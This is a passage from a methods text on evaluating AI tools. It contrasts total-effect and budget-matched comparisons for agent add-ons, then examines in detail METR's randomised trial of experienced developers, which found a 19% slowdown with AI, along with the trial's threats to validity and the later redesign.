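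Zhang calls the first comparison the total effect of deploying the module. The module's extra computation is part of what the company would deploy, so it isn't a confounder, and the lack of a matched budget isn't a flaw. The effect of replacing one module with another is also a total effect, but for a different decision. Many papers on better ways to search a library of tools report this second comparison, which doesn't show whether the library is worth having.

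A budget-matched comparison tests efficiency by checking whether the same money would do more good if the agent simply worked for longer. Researchers should set the limit in advance and state how each configuration may spend it. They can't just select runs that happened to cost the same, because the module affects what a run costs.

Zhang discusses a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues that approximated such a comparison. They raised the plain agent's limit from 10 to 15 steps and shortened the web page descriptions it read. The gains from several add-ons then often disappeared. Token use wasn't matched exactly, since the plain agent used fewer tokens than the enhanced agents on most tasks and slightly more on a few. Because the page descriptions changed along with the step limit, the extra steps alone may not explain the plain agent's improvement.

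The finding doesn't invalidate the earlier gains. A company with a fixed 10-step agent and money to spare could still benefit from an add-on, but one choosing between the add-on and five more steps should look at the budget-matched result. Zhang recommends reporting the total effect and the cost of each arm, and adding a comparison under a common budget whenever the claim is about efficiency.

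## A published trial checked step by step

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. The developers expected AI to save them time, but they took longer when they could use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and gives a long list of things that could have gone wrong, so outsiders can check the result step by step.

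### Design and result

Sixteen developers took part. Each worked on an open-source project (one whose code is public), and on average they had contributed to their project for five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether they could use AI on that task. (METR used a different random scheme for 25 early tasks. Leaving them out gives almost the same result.)

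On tasks in the AI arm, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In the no-AI arm, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They did the tasks in any order, typically recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after another developer's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

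The developers completed 136 tasks in the AI arm and 110 in the no-AI arm. The estimand was the relative change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
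| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims. The 99.5% interval, which matches that threshold, would run from about −5% to +49%. By that standard, chance could plausibly explain the measured slowdown, but not the gap between the result and the forecasts.

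### The completed checklist

In this table, a threat is excluded if the evidence rules out a large effect, bounded if the evidence limits the effect, and open if it does neither.

| Check | Threat | Status | What it would do to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Developers ignored the AI, or used it when they shouldn't have | Excluded | Shrink the slowdown |
| Pair | Being in a study made them use AI too much | Open | Exaggerate the slowdown |
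| Assignment | The AI arm had harder tasks | Bounded | Exaggerate the slowdown |
| Who and what stayed out | Keen AI users stayed away, or developers held back tasks that suited AI | Open | Make AI look worse than it is across all their work |
| Carry-over | One task affected the time spent on another | Open | Either |
| Unfinished tasks | Hard tasks disappeared from the no-AI arm | Bounded | Exaggerate the slowdown |
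| Timekeeping | Developers misreported their time | Excluded for recorded tasks, bounded for missing review times | Either |
| Averaging | The statistical model gives the wrong average | Bounded | Probably understate the slowdown |
| Productivity | Developers did more or better work with AI | Open | Exaggerate the loss of productivity |

### Permission to use AI

The trial compared allowing developers to use AI with forbidding it. METR labelled screen recordings to see how far developers followed the rules. In 16.4% of the 44 recordings from the AI arm, developers never prompted a model, although they used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of tasks in that arm. They used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings from the no-AI arm. Both departures made the arms more alike, so they could have hidden part of a slowdown but not created one.

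Permission to use the AI could slow the developers down even though they were free to ignore it, probably because they thought it was helping. Even after the study, they believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

Several developers also said that the experiment sometimes led them to overuse AI, so some of the 19% slowdown could come from being in a study about AI. Becker and colleagues report a similar slowdown for overusers and normal users in one place, but a greater slowdown for overusers in another.

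### Tasks and developers that stayed out

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two arms fair for the tasks that developers submitted. The AI arm happened to get slightly harder tasks, which developers had forecast would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for those in the no-AI arm. The difference is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.28), and the main analysis adjusts for it.

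Randomisation can't correct for tasks being left out of the trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, where he thought AI might have helped more. METR had asked for tasks of under two hours where possible, which also favoured small, well-defined work. Becker and colleagues aren't sure which way this biased the result, because small, well-defined tasks may suit both an AI and an expert.

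Developers who rely heavily on AI may have chosen not to join the trial. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join again because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their work. METR also excluded one developer for widespread cheating. Each developer had tasks in both arms, so the exclusion doesn't unbalance the comparison, but that developer may have found AI especially useful.

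### Carry-over between one developer's tasks

Developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the time a task takes then depends on more than whether AI was allowed on that task. For example, developers get faster with practice and slower when they are tired. He concludes that this design can't give a precise estimate of the speedup.

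Becker and colleagues raise the same possibility. If developers did the no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would take longer even if the AI helped. No developer reported doing this, but METR couldn't see the developers' entire workflow and doesn't rule it out. Anything a developer learned from the AI could also speed up later no-AI tasks, which would make the AI look less helpful.

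METR's best evidence here is that leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks gave a similar slowdown, so inexperience with Cursor probably doesn't explain the result. This test doesn't address tiredness or knowledge carried from one task to another. Randomising the task order would have helped. METR promised to do this to a small extent in its recruitment notice, but dropped the plan before the developers started work.

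Recht's conclusion seems too strong, though. METR tossed a coin for each task, so the comparison still identifies an average effect of changing one task's condition while the developer's other tasks remain a mix of some with AI and some without, as in the shared workspaces of the invented study. If the assignment changes when a developer does a task, that effect includes any resulting tiredness, even though the tiredness has nothing to do with how useful the AI is. The effect of having AI for *every* task could be quite different.

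### Tasks that nobody finished

Completion times are missing for 7 tasks in the no-AI arm and 6 in the AI arm because developers didn't get to them. The missing times probably matter little, since the slowdown was 21% among developers who got to all their tasks.

Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. If developers gave up on hard tasks more readily without AI, the tasks left in the no-AI arm would be easier, and work without AI would look faster than it was. Adjusting for forecasts wouldn't fix this, because the hard tasks were harder than expected. METR reviewed the dropped tasks and asked developers about them, and found no sign that they were dropped because AI was banned.

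Becker and colleagues don't break down the 24 by arm. If all of them came from the no-AI arm, the original split would have been nearly even, at 142 to 141. But chance alone produces a split as uneven as 136 to 110 about one time in ten, so the imbalance is a reason to look at the breakdown, not evidence of a fault.

If all 24 tasks came from the no-AI arm, a rough calculation suggests they would have had to take about 2.6 times as long, relative to their forecasts, as the no-AI tasks that developers finished to bring the estimated slowdown to zero. That is an extreme case, but a much milder one would bring the lower end of the interval to zero.

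### Reported time and recorded time

The developers knew which condition they were in and believed that AI was saving them time, which could have biased the times they reported. METR checked those times against the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using recorded times. The developers apparently reported their time on each task accurately, even though they were wrong about AI's overall effect.

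About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so nobody knew how much time their final changes would take. METR filled in the average for the same arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. It also tested two extreme assumptions. Adding an hour to these tasks in the AI arm and nothing in the other gave a slowdown of 23%, and the reverse gave 14%.

### The averaging model

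METR estimated the slowdown with a regression on the logarithm of each task's time, where *T̂*ᵢ is the developer's forecast for task *i* without AI:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise, and it can't introduce bias because the developers made their forecasts before the coin toss.

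Recht criticises the model for assuming that AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor. That assumption is almost certainly false, since METR estimates that only 75% of the developers were slower with AI. But because assignment was random, β is a reasonable estimate of the average change in log time even when the effect varies.

Converting that average into a change in mean time is harder to justify, because it assumes that times are equally spread out in both arms. Suppose AI halves the time for half of the tasks and doubles it for the other half. The average change in log time is zero, but the mean time rises by 25%. If AI makes completion times less predictable, the model will underestimate the increase in total hours.

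The simplest alternative to the regression, dividing the AI arm's mean time by the other arm's, gives a slowdown of 34% instead of the published 19%. Most of the gap comes from the harder tasks in the AI arm. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116/106, leaves a slowdown of about 22%. During the trial, METR described its measure to the expert forecasters as a simple ratio of means, so switching to the regression made the published slowdown smaller.

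The interval is less robust than the estimate. Most methods that allowed for similarities between one developer's tasks gave similar intervals, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Because the lower end is only +2%, a somewhat wider interval could include zero.

Recht would have preferred a plain report of the mean and standard deviation in each condition, and he asked METR to release the data so that others could run their own checks. METR has since published the full dataset.

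### Whether time stands for productivity

METR defined each task before assigning it. This avoids a common problem in studies that count finished tasks or lines of code, where AI can raise the count simply because developers split their work into smaller pieces or accept longer code.

But developers still had some freedom over how much to do within a task. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour in the AI arm, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and the extra lines may have added nothing useful. Some developers said that AI tempted them to do more than they had planned. Those developers slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work caused the slowdown. Code quality looked similar in both arms.

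Developers may also use a tool for reasons other than speed. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone who takes 19% longer but finishes the day with more energy may not be worse off. The trial is therefore better evidence about time per task than about productivity in general.

### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

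| Developers | Change in completion time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR warns against relying on the new figures, so the first two rows can't safely be read as the effect of better AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If AI made a huge difference to the tasks held back and none to the rest, even a perfectly randomised trial of the rest would find no effect. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

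Two other checks became harder to pass. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks in the no-AI arm, and one finished no tasks in that arm. Others had started running AI agents and did unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

METR thinks the new estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. This assumes that the developers held back the tasks AI would have helped with most. Their forecasts in the first trial were far too optimistic on average, which is a reason for caution. But they were better at telling which tasks suited AI, and AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks with the highest forecast speedup. METR's explanation is therefore plausible, but the size of the missing effect is unknown. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a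 year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

METR is considering several replacements for the design. Shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the work studied would be less natural. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce this selection, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might join if they could lose AI for the entire study, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also plans to use surveys, records of ordinary work and tests of agents working alone. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they don't provide a randomised comparison of people with and without it.

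### What the trial supports

In the first trial, these 16 developers worked on tasks they had submitted, in projects they knew well. If dropped tasks and the order of work didn't distort the comparison, allowing them to use early-2025 AI tools increased their average time per completed task by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%) compared with not allowing it.

At least three nearby questions need other pairs:

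- **Do late-2026 tools make these developers faster?** Researchers would have to compare late-2026 tools with no AI, on tasks that developers can't withhold. To find out how much the tools have improved, they should compare late-2026 tools with early-2025 tools. Developers might accept that comparison more readily, because nobody would have to work without AI.
- **Does a developer get more done by using AI for everything?** The pair is AI on every task against AI on none, over several weeks. Researchers would need to randomise whole developers and judge the work they produce, because time per task means little when several agents are running at once.
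- **Would more practice with AI remove the slowdown?** One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now with how well they will perform after years of practice. The first trial can't settle this. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be faster with AI, but a second developer later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero. Researchers could randomly give some developers months of practice and others none, then compare the two groups *with AI allowed in both*. Comparing AI with no AI after the practice could mislead, because developers who rely on AI for months may get slower without it.
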